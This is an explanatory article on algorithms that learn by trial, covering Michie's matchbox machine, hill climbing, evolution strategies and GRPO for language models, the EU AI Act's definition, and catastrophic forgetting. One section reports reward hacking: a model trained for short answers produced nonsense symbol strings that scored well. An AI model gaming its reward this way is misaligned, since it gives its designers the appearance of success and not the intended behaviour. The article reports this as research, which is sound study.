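# Algorithms That Learn Behaviour by Trial Instead of Following Rules Written in Advance

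## Written rules and behaviour learned by trial

Most computer programs follow instructions that a programmer wrote in advance for each kind of situation. Some programs learn their behaviour by trial instead. Their designers supply a goal and a way of scoring results, and an algorithm tries variations of the program's settings and keeps those that score well. The designers never write down the resulting behaviour. Engineers have trained robot arms to grasp objects this way, and the idea goes back to the first years of electronic computing.

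Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe in the United States) is simple enough that both kinds of program can be shown in full. Two players take turns marking a three-by-three grid, one with noughts and the other with crosses, and the first to fill a row, column or diagonal with their own marks wins. If neither player makes a mistake, the game ends in a draw.

### A player written as rules

Rapaport (2002), in *Tic-Tac-Toe Strategy*, a handout for a university course, reproduces a complete player from an encyclopedia article by Albert Zobrist. On each turn the player reads down the list and obeys the first line that applies:

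1. If you have two marks in a line and the third square is empty, complete the line.
2. If your opponent has two marks in such a line, block it.
3. If two lines cross at an empty square, and each holds one of your marks and none of your opponent's, play where they cross. (This creates two threats at once, and the opponent can block only one.)
4. If your opponent could do the same, take that square first.
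5. Otherwise take an empty corner.
6. Otherwise take any empty square.

A program that follows this list is a hand-specified procedure, meaning that a person wrote its response to each kind of situation. Anyone can work out with a pencil what it will do in a given position, and can find its faults the same way. For instance, the list has no line about the centre square. This does no harm to a player who moves first, but a player who moves second and follows the list will answer a corner opening with another corner, and from there a competent opponent wins. Adding the missing line fixes the fault.

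The experiments in *Flexible Strategy Use in Young Children's Tic-Tac-Toe* (1993) indicate that children's tic-tac-toe strategies consist of rules, and that children add new rules one at a time.

### A player made of matchboxes

Donald Michie had worked alongside Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker. By 1960 he was lecturing in surgical science at Edinburgh. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes in *Machine Learning Explained* that this post gave Michie little claim to use a computer, so he built a learning machine out of matchboxes and coloured beads. He called it MENACE, for Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine.

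Michie (1963) describes the machine's design in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*. The machine always moves first. It has one box for each of the 287 positions that a first player can face, counting rotations and mirror images as the same position. The boxes hold coloured beads, and each colour stands for a square. To get the machine's move, a human operator finds the box for the current position, then shakes and tilts it. The first bead to roll into a V-shaped partition decides the square. The operator leaves the box open and continues the game.

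When the game ends in a win, the operator adds to each open box three extra beads of the colour it produced. After a draw, the operator adds one. After a loss, the operator removes from each open box the bead that decided its move.

Symmetry leaves only three choices for the opening move, so the first box holds white beads for a corner, lilac for the middle of an edge and gold for the centre, four of each. The chance of a corner opening is 4 in 12, or 33%. If the machine opens in a corner and wins, the box then holds seven white beads out of fifteen, and the chance rises to 47%. After a draw it would be 5 in 13 (38%), and after a loss 3 in 11 (27%).

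The probabilities of late moves change much faster, because Michie put fewer beads in the later boxes: three of each colour for the machine's second move, two for its third and one for its fourth. A fourth-move box with three empty squares to choose from starts with three beads. One win raises the chosen move's probability from 33% to 67%, while one loss reduces it to zero, so the machine never makes that move again. Michie reasoned that the more recent a choice, the greater its probable share of the blame or credit for the result. This is a rough way to assign blame, because a sound corner opening also loses a bead when a blunder three moves later loses the game.

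Both players have what computer scientists call a policy, which is the rule, written or learned, that turns what a system observes into what it does. Here the observation is the board and the action is a move. Zobrist's list is one policy, and the contents of the matchboxes and the routine for drawing a bead together form another. Unlike Zobrist's list, the matchbox policy has parameters, which are adjustable numbers that alter what it does. Brooks treats the number of beads of one colour in one box as a parameter, and counts 1,087 parameters in his reconstruction, which has 304 boxes to Michie's 287. A trial is one run of a policy that ends in a score, so for Michie's machine a trial is a game.

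The objective is the measure of success that learning should raise, while the reward is the score that a particular trial or action receives. Changing the objective can change which reward works best, even in the same game. Gardner (1962), in *How to build a game-learning machine*, a magazine column that made Michie's invention widely known, designed a smaller matchbox machine, with 24 boxes, for a game with three pawns a side. Gardner wanted it to reach perfect play in as few games as possible, so the operator took away only the bead for the last move after each loss and added nothing after a win. In a typical run, the machine played perfectly after 36 games, 11 of which it had lost. Gardner suggested that adding beads after wins might work better if the objective were instead to win the most games in a 25-game tournament.

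Michie also changed his own reward. When he moved the experiment to a Pegasus 2 computer, the program at first reached conclusions too early and never fully unlearned them. He attributed this to rewards that were too strong. He then had the program compare each result with a running average of past results, so a draw earned a reward if it had usually been losing and a penalty if it had usually been winning.

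Gardner, drawing on an essay Michie published in 1961, reports that the matchbox machine's first tournament ran to 220 games over two days. The machine soon opened only in the corner, and after the twentieth game it was drawing consistently. Michie tried to trap it with unsound moves, which worked until the machine adapted to them. He stopped after losing eight games out of ten.

Brooks could not reproduce anything that good in simulation. He suspects that Michie taught the machine carefully, choosing games that would instruct it. Michie's remarks give this some support. He found that the machine learned much more slowly against random play than against an expert or a player with fixed habits, because a predictable opponent leads it through far fewer positions. Brooks trained simulated machines for 4,000 games against three kinds of opponent, then switched the learning off and tested them.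 He also tested a player that followed two written rules (complete a line, otherwise block one) and moved at random when neither applied. The figures are percentages of wins, draws and losses.

| Player | Against random play | Against perfect play | Against perfect play with a quarter of moves random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matchboxes, untrained | 59 / 13 / 28 | 0 / 24 / 76 | 27 / 19 / 53 |
| Matchboxes, trained on random play | 86 / 8 / 6 | 0 / 28 / 72 | 50 / 20 / 30 |
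| Matchboxes, trained on perfect play | 71 / 15 / 14 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 38 / 48 / 14 |
| Matchboxes, trained on the fallible expert | 90 / 8 / 2 | 0 / 99 / 1 | 56 / 42 / 2 |
| Two written rules | 86 / 10 / 4 | 0 / 82 / 18 | 51 / 37 / 13 |

Against a random opponent, two written rules did about as well as 4,000 games of trial. Training on the fallible expert did better than the two rules against every opponent, but Zobrist's full list is better still at avoiding defeat, since a first player who follows it never loses. Noughts and crosses is a poor example of the benefits of learning by trial, because people understand the game completely and can write down how to play it.

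The table also shows how much learned behaviour depends on the trials behind it. The machine that trained on perfect play never lost to a perfect player, but it lost 14% of its games to a weaker one. Brooks thinks this is because it never won during training, so no winning move ever gained a bead. The machine also cannot apply what it learns in one box to another. It has no concept of "three in a row", so adding a bead for a move that completes a diagonal does not affect the box for a different position with the same diagonal open. Anyone can open the boxes and count the beads, but the counts do not explain why a move is good or bad.

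### Rules, examples and scored trials

The boxes could also be filled by imitation, again without written rules. An expert could play a few hundred games while an assistant noted the expert's move in each position, and the assistant could then stock each box to match. The machine would not need to win or lose any games to learn, because the expert would have already supplied the right answers. Spam filters learn this way from emails that people have labelled as spam or not spam.

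A program's behaviour can come from rules that a person wrote, from examples of correct behaviour, or from trials that end in a score. An example shows the correct move, but a score shows only how the trial turned out. When Michie's machine lost, the result didn't show which of its three or four moves was bad or what would have been better, so the machine had to find good moves by chance. But with scores, nobody needs to know the right answer beforehand, provided that somebody can recognise a good result.

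Reinforcement learning uses rewards, instead of examples of correct actions, to learn which actions to take. Michie's machine is an early case. Related methods used today include policy gradients, which vary a policy's actions, and evolution strategies, which vary its parameters directly.

Real systems often combine written rules with learning by trial. Michie designed much of his machine by hand. He decided which positions count as the same, supplied beads only for legal moves, and set the rewards. Samuel also combined the two in a draughts program, described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). He gave it a list of quantities that might matter in a position, and it learned by trial how much each one mattered and whether it was good or bad. After eight or ten hours of machine time, such a program could play better than the person who wrote it.

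### Cases near the border

A heating controller is a harder case. Suppose it sets the heater's power by a fixed formula, which multiplies the gap between the desired and actual temperature by one number, called a gain, and adds the gap accumulated over time multiplied by a second gain. If the first gain is 20% of full power per degree, a room that has just fallen two degrees below the target gets 40%. Suppose the controller then tries 25% per degree the following night, scores each night by how far the temperature was from the target, and keeps the gain that scored better.

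This is learning by trial as defined above, because the gains are parameters, each night is a trial, and nobody chose the final values. But an engineer wrote the formula, and learning set only its two gains. The controller cannot learn any behaviour that the formula cannot express, such as starting early on Mondays.

A system can adjust itself without learning by trial. Many self-tuning heating controllers give the room a burst of heat, measure how it responds, and look up the gains in an engineer's table. Their parameters change, but they do not choose the new values by scoring the results. They follow a rule the engineer wrote for setting the gains, in addition to the rule for setting the heat.

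The homeostat selected its settings by a very simple form of trial. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, built it in 1948 from four Royal Air Force bomb-control units. Each unit had a pivoted magnet, and he connected the units so that a push on one disturbed the others. The settings stayed the same as long as the magnets swung back towards the centre. If a magnet moved beyond its limits, the machine switched settings at random until a combination kept the magnets stable. Ashby compared this to natural selection, with stable patterns of behaviour replacing unstable ones.

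It seems fair to call Ashby's homeostat a trial-and-error system that accumulates no skill. It scores each setting only as in bounds or out, so a near miss counts the same as a wild failure, and the next setting doesn't depend on the last. After a new disturbance it goes back to searching at random, whereas Michie's machine retained something from every game. Still, Ashby did not pick the settings that worked. The homeostat kept them because they met his standard of success.

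An engineer can design an antenna by having a program bend a simulated wire into thousands of shapes, scoring the reception of each, and manufacturing the best one. This search finds the shape by trial, but it produces a design rather than a way of behaving. The finished antenna has no policy, because it doesn't observe or choose anything.

If the operator of Michie's machine stopped adding and removing beads, its parameters would no longer change, but it would still answer different boards with different moves, and those moves would still come from past trials. A system that has stopped learning in this way is called frozen, and Brooks in effect did the same thing before each test. The homeostat, which reset itself whenever something upset it, is a crude example of the opposite, continual learning, in which a system keeps learning while people use it.

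### The line in European law

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies only to AI systems, so it has to distinguish them from software that follows written rules. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one that works with some degree of autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

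Companies can find the official interpretation of those words in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The Commission published the draft on 6 February 2025, and the final text is dated 29 July.

Software that sorts a database by fixed criteria falls outside the definition, and Zobrist's list seems to as well. A spam filter that learns from labelled emails falls inside, as does a robot arm that learns from reward. Stopping a system from learning after deployment doesn't change whether it is covered. Under Article 3(1), an AI system "may" adapt after deployment, which the European Commission reads as making adaptation optional.

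In borderline cases, the Commission considers more than whether a person wrote the rules. It counts early medical expert systems as AI, although human experts supplied their knowledge, because the software draws conclusions from that knowledge by logical inference. It also excludes some systems whose parameters come from data. In its view, well-established optimisation methods, including linear and logistic regression, do not go beyond "basic data processing", and many years of settled use can be a sign of this. It excludes a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average "due to its performance". That reason concerns how much a system can do and has little to do with where its behaviour came from. Michie's bead-counting is about as basic as a learning rule can be, and the Commission gives no threshold for deciding whether a computer version of it would count as AI.

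The Commission counts reinforcement learning, which it describes as learning by trial and error, as AI. But it also lists "trial-and-error strategies" among the classical heuristics that it excludes, and gives the example of a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions by a formula that a person wrote. One can reconcile the two positions, because the chess program tries and discards moves within a single turn and starts the next game unchanged, whereas training changes the robot arm's policy. However, the Commission also names "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make something an AI system, and looking ahead through chess moves is clearly a search method.

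The heating controller is also hard to classify. Self-adjusting systems may fall outside the definition if their adjustments improve "computational performance" and do not alter their decision-making models "in an intelligent way". A controller that learns its gains changes its decisions about heat rather than its computing speed, so the exemption does not clearly apply. But it adjusts only two numbers in a textbook formula, which hardly seems like the intelligent adjustment the Commission has in mind, so a lawyer could argue for or against the exemption.

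The European Commission does not claim to have settled these questions. It warns against applying the definition mechanically and has promised to update its guidelines as new cases arise. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The answers matter less than one might expect because the Act imposes duties mainly on particular uses, and the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no regulatory requirements under it.

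## How an algorithm experiments with its own parameters

The simplest way to learn by trial is to change a parameter, run another trial and keep the change if the score improves. Computer scientists call this hill climbing because each change that is kept raises the score. The heating controller that tried a gain of 25% after a night at 20% was a hill climber with a single parameter. With many parameters, a hill climber also needs a way to choose which ones to change together and by how much.

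### Hill climbing in a wind tunnel

Ingo Rechenberg, Hans-Paul Schwefel and Peter Bienert, three students at the Technical University of Berlin, ran into this problem in 1964 when they wanted to find shapes with low air resistance. Nobody could calculate such shapes, so they experimented in a wind tunnel with a row of six flat planks joined by five adjustable hinges. The blog post *Evolutionary Computation Classics* (2006) gives the number of possible shapes as 345,025,251, which is what five hinges with 51 settings each would allow. The students chose this setup because they already knew that the flat shape had the least drag, so they could check the result. Like the antenna in the previous section, the planks have no policy, but the same procedure works on any list of numbers, including a policy's parameters.

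Adjusting one hinge at a time failed because the search ended with the planks folded into an S, which no change to a single hinge could improve. For a simpler example, suppose a shape has two settings, x and y, and its score is x + y minus three times the gap between them. When both are 0, the score is 0. Raising x alone to 1 gives 1 − 3 = −2, and lowering it to −1 gives −4. The same is true of y, so a search that changes one setting at a time stops here, even though raising both to 1 would give a score of 2.

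Rechenberg proposed changing all the hinges at once, at random, with small changes more common than large ones, and keeping the new shape only if it had less drag. The students had no computer, so they tossed gaming chips with a plus on one side and a minus on the other. In the simplest version, two pluses moved a hinge one way, two minuses moved it the other way, and one of each left it alone. This way, x and y in the example above would rise together in one attempt out of sixteen on average, and the search would escape.

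The search arrived at a nearly flat shape, although critics had predicted that it would need years, or even millions of years. It did not reach a completely flat one because the drag measurements were too coarse to distinguish flat from almost flat. Schwefel later used the method at the electrical company AEG to shape a nozzle for a mixture of steam and water, whose flow nobody could calculate. He and a colleague built the nozzles from conical pieces and tested them one after another, finding 45 improvements in about 200 trials.

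The size of the changes matters a great deal. In 1965 Schwefel simulated the method on a Zuse Z23 computer and found that a search with fixed steps could stop at a point that was not even a local peak, if the good scores lay along a ridge at an angle that none of the permitted steps followed. The group then switched to random changes of any size, drawn from a bell curve. Rechenberg later added a rule for adjusting the width of the curve. If more than a fifth of recent changes were improvements, which suggests that the steps are too small, the rule widens the curve. If fewer than a fifth were, which suggests that the steps overshoot, it narrows the curve.

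Adjusting the step size helps only if similar settings produce similar scores. This is roughly what Rechenberg (2000), in *Case studies in evolutionary experimentation and computation*, calls "strong causality", which he gives as the condition for success. A combination lock does not meet this condition. The lock stays shut whether one digit is wrong or all of them are, so trial and error is no better than guessing.

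### Genetic algorithms

A hill climber keeps one candidate at a time, while a genetic algorithm keeps a population and combines its members. John Holland developed the method at the University of Michigan in the 1960s and 1970s. The algorithm scores every candidate, selects the better ones as parents, makes children by joining part of one parent to part of another (crossover), and adds a few random changes (mutation). The children then become the next population.

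A standard exercise is to find the string of five binary digits with the most ones, when the algorithm receives only the number of ones in each string it tries. Suppose two parents are 11100 and 00111, with three ones each. If the algorithm cuts both after the second digit and swaps the ends, one child is 11111, the best possible string, and the other is 00100, which has a single one and will probably leave no descendants. Crossover has combined good parts of two strings that arose separately. If both parents had a zero in the same place, crossover could not have put a one there, so the algorithm also needs mutation.

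The Berlin students left out crossover because they could not test several objects in several wind tunnels at once. Crossover also has a drawback for neural networks. Two networks can do the same job with their internal units in a different order, and a child that takes half its weights from each may do the job badly. In 2017 Felipe Petroski Such and colleagues used a genetic algorithm with mutation alone on networks with up to about four million parameters.

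### Evolution strategies

Hill climbing throws away every variant that fails to improve on the current one, and a genetic algorithm throws away most of the weaker ones. Yet bad results are informative. If raising a parameter made the score much worse, lowering it would probably help. The evolution strategies in use today grew out of the Berlin experiments, but they use the scores of all the variants, good and bad, to work out a single move. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, apply this rule at each step:

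θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ zᵢεᵢ

Here θ (theta) is the list of all the policy's current parameters, and the arrow means that the result on the right replaces θ. N is the number of variants in each step, and i numbers them from 1 to N. For each variant, the computer draws one random number per parameter from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It multiplies this list of numbers, εᵢ (epsilon), by a noise scale σ (sigma), which sets how far the variants lie from θ, and runs a trial with the parameters θ + σεᵢ.

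The trial ends in a reward Rᵢ. The computer subtracts the mean of the N rewards from Rᵢ and divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation to get zᵢ, which is positive for better-than-average variants and negative for worse ones. Σ (capital sigma) means adding up over all the variants, and the learning rate α (alpha) scales the move.

With a single parameter, θ, a step is simple enough to work through by hand. In this example, the reward is −(θ − 3)², which is highest when θ is 3. The algorithm receives only the rewards, not this formula. It starts at θ = 0, where the reward is −9, with σ = 0.5, α = 0.5 and four variants whose random draws are 1, −1, 0.5 and −0.5.

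| εᵢ | Parameter tried | Reward | zᵢ | zᵢεᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −6.25 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| −1 | −0.5 | −12.25 | −1.30 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −7.56 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| −0.5 | −0.25 | −10.56 | −0.59 | 0.30 |

The rewards have a mean of −9.16 and a standard deviation of 2.37. The last column adds up to 3.16, and dividing by four gives 0.79. Multiplying by α moves θ from 0 to about 0.39, where the reward is about −6.8. The worst variant contributed most to this increase, because its z and ε are both negative and their product is positive. Standardizing the rewards makes their units irrelevant, so θ would have moved to the same place if they had all been a hundred times larger.

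With a policy of a billion parameters, each ε is a list of a billion numbers, and the arithmetic is otherwise the same. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why the method works. Before standardization and with suitable scaling, the average of many such moves equals the gradient of a smoothed version of the objective. A gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each measuring how much a small increase in that parameter would raise the score. The smoothed objective is the mean reward of all the variants that the noise could produce around θ.

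Smoothing lets the method work with rewards that have no slope. Suppose a trial scores 1 if the parameter is at least 3 and 0 otherwise. At θ = 2, a tiny change in the parameter makes no difference to the score. But with a noise scale of 0.5, about 2% of the variants around 2 succeed, against 16% of those around 2.5, so the average reward rises towards 3 and the successes move θ in that direction. From θ = 0, however, only about one variant in a billion would succeed, so the search would have almost no information about which way to move, as with the lock.

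### Varying the actions instead

An evolution strategy alters the parameters before a trial starts, while a policy gradient keeps them fixed during the trial and varies the actions. Michie's matchbox machine also varied its actions, choosing each move by drawing a bead at random. To train it with an evolution strategy, the operator would randomly add and remove beads across all 287 boxes, play some games, restore the original beads and repeat with a new random arrangement. After several rounds, the operator would shift the original contents towards the arrangements that had won most.

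Policy gradient methods use calculus to adjust a program's parameters. A neural network assigns a probability to each possible action, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. After receiving a reward, the algorithm calculates for every parameter whether a small increase would have made the chosen actions more or less likely. It then adjusts all the parameters to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The calculation, called backpropagation, works through the network's layers from output to input. It requires the slopes of the action probabilities but not of the reward, so the reward can come from a game result or a person's verdict.

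For language models, the actions are tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model produces one at a time. The version of the method commonly used for these models is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes several answers to the same question, a checking program scores them, and GRPO standardizes the scores within that group, much as an evolution strategy standardizes scores across variants.

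Suppose one of four answers is right and scores 1, while the others score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. GRPO applies an answer's number to every token in it, so training makes all the tokens in the right answer more likely, including any that contributed nothing, and those in the wrong answers less likely. When all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, their scores are the same and GRPO can't learn from them.

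GRPO also limits how far one batch of answers can change the model. It compares each token's new probability with its old one and gives no further credit for changes beyond a set ratio. With a limit of 20%, a token in a good answer that had a probability of 10% earns no further credit for rising above 12%. Many set-ups also penalise drift from the original model, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the probabilities move apart.

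### Gradients, memory and trials

Backpropagation works only if a policy's output varies smoothly with its parameters. Hill climbing, genetic algorithms and evolution strategies need only a score, so they can also adjust a physical object, such as a folded plank, or a program full of hard cut-offs.

They save memory too. Backpropagation has to store intermediate results from every layer, the gradients and usually some running averages of the gradients. Qiu and colleagues store none of this, nor the random numbers behind each variant. A computer's random-number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, known as a seed. The program can therefore add noise to the model one layer at a time, run the trial, then regenerate the noise from its seed and subtract it. Machines that share the work need to exchange only seeds and rewards.

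| Method | What it varies | Needs backpropagation? | What it must store | Trials before each update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill climbing | Parameters | No | The best candidate and one variant | One |
| Genetic algorithm | Parameters | No | The population, or the seeds to rebuild it | One or more per member |
| Evolution strategy | Parameters | No | One model, plus seeds and rewards | One or more per variant, often with about 30 variants |
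| GRPO | Actions | Yes | The model, gradients and intermediate results | Several answers to each question, often 8 |

The drawback of an evolution strategy is the number of trials it needs. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a language model with an evolution strategy and with GRPO on sets of 200 questions. In one series of experiments, the evolution strategy used 30 variants for 100 steps, or 600,000 answers per task. GRPO wrote eight answers to each question in each of 20 passes, or 32,000 answers. Each GRPO answer takes more computation because backpropagation follows it. When Ba and colleagues gave the two methods equal computation, they allowed the evolution strategy 32 variants and GRPO eight answers per question. Neither method suits a task that allows only a few dozen trials, and engineers have other techniques for such tasks.

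### Thirty variants and billions of parameters

Until recently, most researchers thought that evolution strategies could not train a large language model. In 2019, Anirudh Vemula and colleagues found that the difficulty of exploring parameters grows with the square of their number, while the difficulty of exploring actions depends on the range of actions and the length of the trial. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more variants per step on networks with at most a few million parameters, so training billions of parameters looked hopeless.

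Qiu and colleagues nevertheless used 30 variants per step to tune all the parameters of seven language models, which ranged in size from half a billion to eight billion parameters. The models came from two freely downloadable families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. They were trained on Countdown, a task that involves combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Each model trained on 200 problems and was then tested on 2,000 new ones. The three-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 10.0% of the new problems before training, 32.5% after GRPO and 60.5% after the evolution strategy.

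*Evolution Strategies at Scale* first appeared in September 2025, and a revised version, dated February 2026, went to that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. The revision includes results from a stronger implementation of GRPO, which reached 37.8% on the same model, or 43.8% with a variant of the method. The evolution strategy still came first on all seven models, but its lead over the best competitor ranged from 0.9 to 16.7 percentage points and was largest on the three-billion-parameter Qwen model. GRPO's results can depend heavily on the implementation. The smallest Qwen model scored 0.5% with one version and 13.0% with another.

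Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison in January 2026. They used Qiu's code for the evolution strategy, 200 training examples per task and two of the same models. The two groups' Countdown results, in per cent, are far apart:

| Model | Evolution strategy, Qiu and colleagues | Best GRPO, Qiu and colleagues | Evolution strategy, Abdi and colleagues | GRPO, Abdi and colleagues |
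|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 37.3 | 31.0 | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 16.8 | 14.9 | 15.2 | 37.6 |

On the Llama model, the evolution strategy did about equally well in both studies, while GRPO did more than twice as well in the second. The most likely explanation is that the GRPO settings in the first study suited that model badly, even though both groups used the same software library for these runs. The Qwen results are harder to explain, since the evolution strategy itself gained almost 16 points. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because Abdi and colleagues report the best accuracy reached during training. They suggest differences in implementation, settings or evaluation as possible explanations.

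Abdi and colleagues also tested three sets of mathematics problems. They describe the evolution strategy as within three or four points of GRPO. This matches the mathematics results, but with the Llama model on Countdown, the evolution strategy trailed GRPO by 22 points.

Other comparisons also found the two methods close. In Hoy and colleagues' experiments with a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, 300 steps of the evolution strategy beat GRPO on all four tasks, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. Ba and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of computation and found GRPO ahead by 1.2 to 3.0 points in average accuracy on single answers, although the evolution strategy did better when a model had many attempts at each question. Evolution strategies therefore seem able to train large language models about as well as GRPO. The 28-point lead on one model reflects the version of GRPO used in that comparison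 more than a general difference between the methods.

Thirty random directions can be enough among billions partly because training starts from a model that already has most of the necessary abilities, so comparatively few directions matter. Ba and colleagues found that larger models can be trained with fewer variants. When they cut the number from 64 to 16, the reward on school mathematics problems fell by 0.035 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for a half-billion-parameter model, but by only 0.003 for a model six times larger.

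The kind of reward also matters. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han try to explain why some set-ups succeed with N = 1 while others need about 30. Those that succeed with N = 1 use a reward that depends on the exact probability the model gives to the correct answer, so even a tiny change in the parameters changes the reward. The others mark each answer right or wrong, so two variants can easily get the same score, and a tie doesn't show which way to move the parameters.

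### A reward for short answers

Qiu and colleagues also trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to be brief. They used only two training questions: what is 3 + 5, and can penguins fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds? The reward depended solely on how close the answer's length was to that of a short reference answer. Any single character therefore earned full marks for the sum. (The reference answer about penguins was "No", which contradicts the question's own premises, but only its length counted.)

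GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols when it had no drift penalty or a weak one. This is reward hacking, scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. A stronger penalty prevented it. The evolution strategy achieved similar rewards without a penalty and never produced the nonsense.

In Qiu and colleagues' explanation, GRPO picks tokens at random, so it occasionally picks a symbol that earns a high reward, and training then makes that symbol more likely. An evolution strategy moves towards regions where many slightly different models score well, and a trick that works for one exact set of parameters may fail when noise is added to them. This is plausible, but two training questions and four runs per setting are little evidence that evolution strategies resist reward hacking in general. Either method would still favour a trick that works despite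 small changes to the parameters.

### Whether old skills survive

Tuning a model for one task can damage its other abilities, and researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting. Abdi and colleagues looked for this by training the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown and testing the model at intervals on HellaSwag, a test of finding the most sensible continuation of a short description. With the evolution strategy, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10% below its best, whereas it stayed level with GRPO.

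Abdi and colleagues attribute the loss to how far the parameters moved. One can measure this distance by squaring the change in each parameter, adding up the squares and taking the square root. After 500 steps, the evolution strategy had moved the parameters about a thousand times as far as GRPO had.

In April 2026 Hoy and colleagues explained why the distances differ so much. If a parameter has no effect on the reward, its slope is zero, which gives GRPO no basis for changing it. An evolution strategy still adds noise to that parameter in every variant, then averages the noise using weights unrelated to it. The average is rarely exactly zero, so the parameter takes a small random step each time and nothing pulls it back. If all d parameters behaved like this for T steps, the expected squared distance from the start would be α²Td/N.

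This formula closely fits the measurements by Hoy and colleagues. With a learning rate of 0.00075, 30 variants and four billion parameters, it predicts a distance of 86.6 after 100 steps and 173.2 after 400, and they measured 87.3 and 173.0. Under GRPO, the distances after the same numbers of steps were 1.0 and 1.8. Across the experiment, the evolution strategy's changes were 87 to 107 times larger than GRPO's.

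The model learns even though nearly all the movement is random drift, because the useful part of each step points in roughly the same direction every time. The useful parts therefore add up in proportion to the number of steps, while the drift grows only with the square root of that number. Over 100 steps, the useful part becomes 100 times as large and the drift ten times. Much of the drift also makes little difference to the task. When Ba and colleagues undid the smaller changes in trained models, they could reset between 78% and 93% of the altered parameters to their original values with little effect on the trained task.

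The drift can still affect other abilities. Hoy and colleagues trained their Qwen model on four tasks in a row: Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and yes-or-no reading questions. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the evolution strategy lowered the score from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO raised it to 78.3%. But on a test of following instructions, the evolution strategy raised the score by 2.2 points and GRPO lowered it by 1.3.

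Training on new tasks also reduced the evolution strategy's accuracy on earlier ones. Its accuracy on Countdown fell from 74.5% just after training on that task to 64.9% after training on the other three, averaged over three runs that varied widely. GRPO's accuracy rose from 69.2% to 70.5%. In a single run with a Llama model, the evolution strategy lost almost half of its Countdown accuracy and GRPO lost none.

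In August 2026, Ba and colleagues disputed that large parameter movements cause forgetting. They trained three models on GSM8K, a set of about 7,500 school mathematics problems, and a fourth on harder mathematics. The evolution strategy moved the parameters 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, but the models mostly kept their skills on tests of general knowledge, science and programming. Across 19 such comparisons, the largest fall in single-answer accuracy was 2.7 points, and many scores rose. They think Abdi's earlier result came from overfitting, in which a model adapts too closely to a small training set, and note that it was based on one model, one trained task and one test of older skills.

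These results show that a model's parameters can change a lot without the model forgetting much. They are weaker evidence that overfitting caused the forgetting in the earlier study, because the two studies used different training data, trained tasks and tests. The largest of the three GSM8K models also adds little evidence, because training with the evolution strategy did not improve its score on the task, which went from 91.8% to 91.0%.

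Two further results give reason to doubt that small training sets are the whole explanation. In Abdi's study, a model trained with GRPO on the same 200 examples showed no forgetting. Hoy and colleagues also used 200 examples per task. They saw no overfitting when they trained on each task separately, but the MMLU score still fell when they trained on the tasks in sequence.

The length of training may matter at least as much. In Abdi's experiment the losses continued after the model had stopped improving at Countdown, and in Hoy's, 300 steps per task did much more damage to earlier tasks than 100. The drift formula predicts this. It also implies that quartering the number of steps, or using four times as many variants, should halve the random drift whatever the size of the training set. To separate the two explanations, someone could repeat Abdi's experiment with the same number of steps but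 thousands of Countdown problems instead of 200.

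## Learning where there are few examples to copy

Training a language model on one task in the last section took between 32,000 and 600,000 answers, which is practical when a computer can write and mark them. For many tasks, engineers can't get that many marked answers. They call these tasks data-poor, a term that covers three different problems.

One reason an algorithm may have to learn by trial is that no record of correct behaviour exists. In a Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, says a teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but can't supply the muscle movements for pronouncing "Paris". Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, adds that if he moved his own mouth and tongue exactly as Sutton does, a very different sound would come out.

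The second problem is that each trial is expensive or dangerous. A trial on a robot takes time, wears out its parts and may break it. The third problem is that data are plentiful but the cases that matter are rare. If a dangerous situation arises once in 10,000 drives on average, there is a 37% chance that a record of 10,000 drives doesn't contain it.

Learning by trial doesn't need examples to copy because it produces its own data. Michie's matchbox machine needed only an opponent and the result of each game. But running the trials can become a bigger problem, since learning from scores takes many trials and a lot of them fail. Rare cases also remain a problem because they are just as rare in ordinary trials.

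### Simulators and their errors

The usual remedy for expensive trials is a simulator, a program that calculates what would happen in the real world. A simulated robot can fall a million times without damage, and many copies can practise at once. Engineers can also make rare events frequent, for example by having a tyre burst in every tenth simulated drive, but they have to think of each event first.

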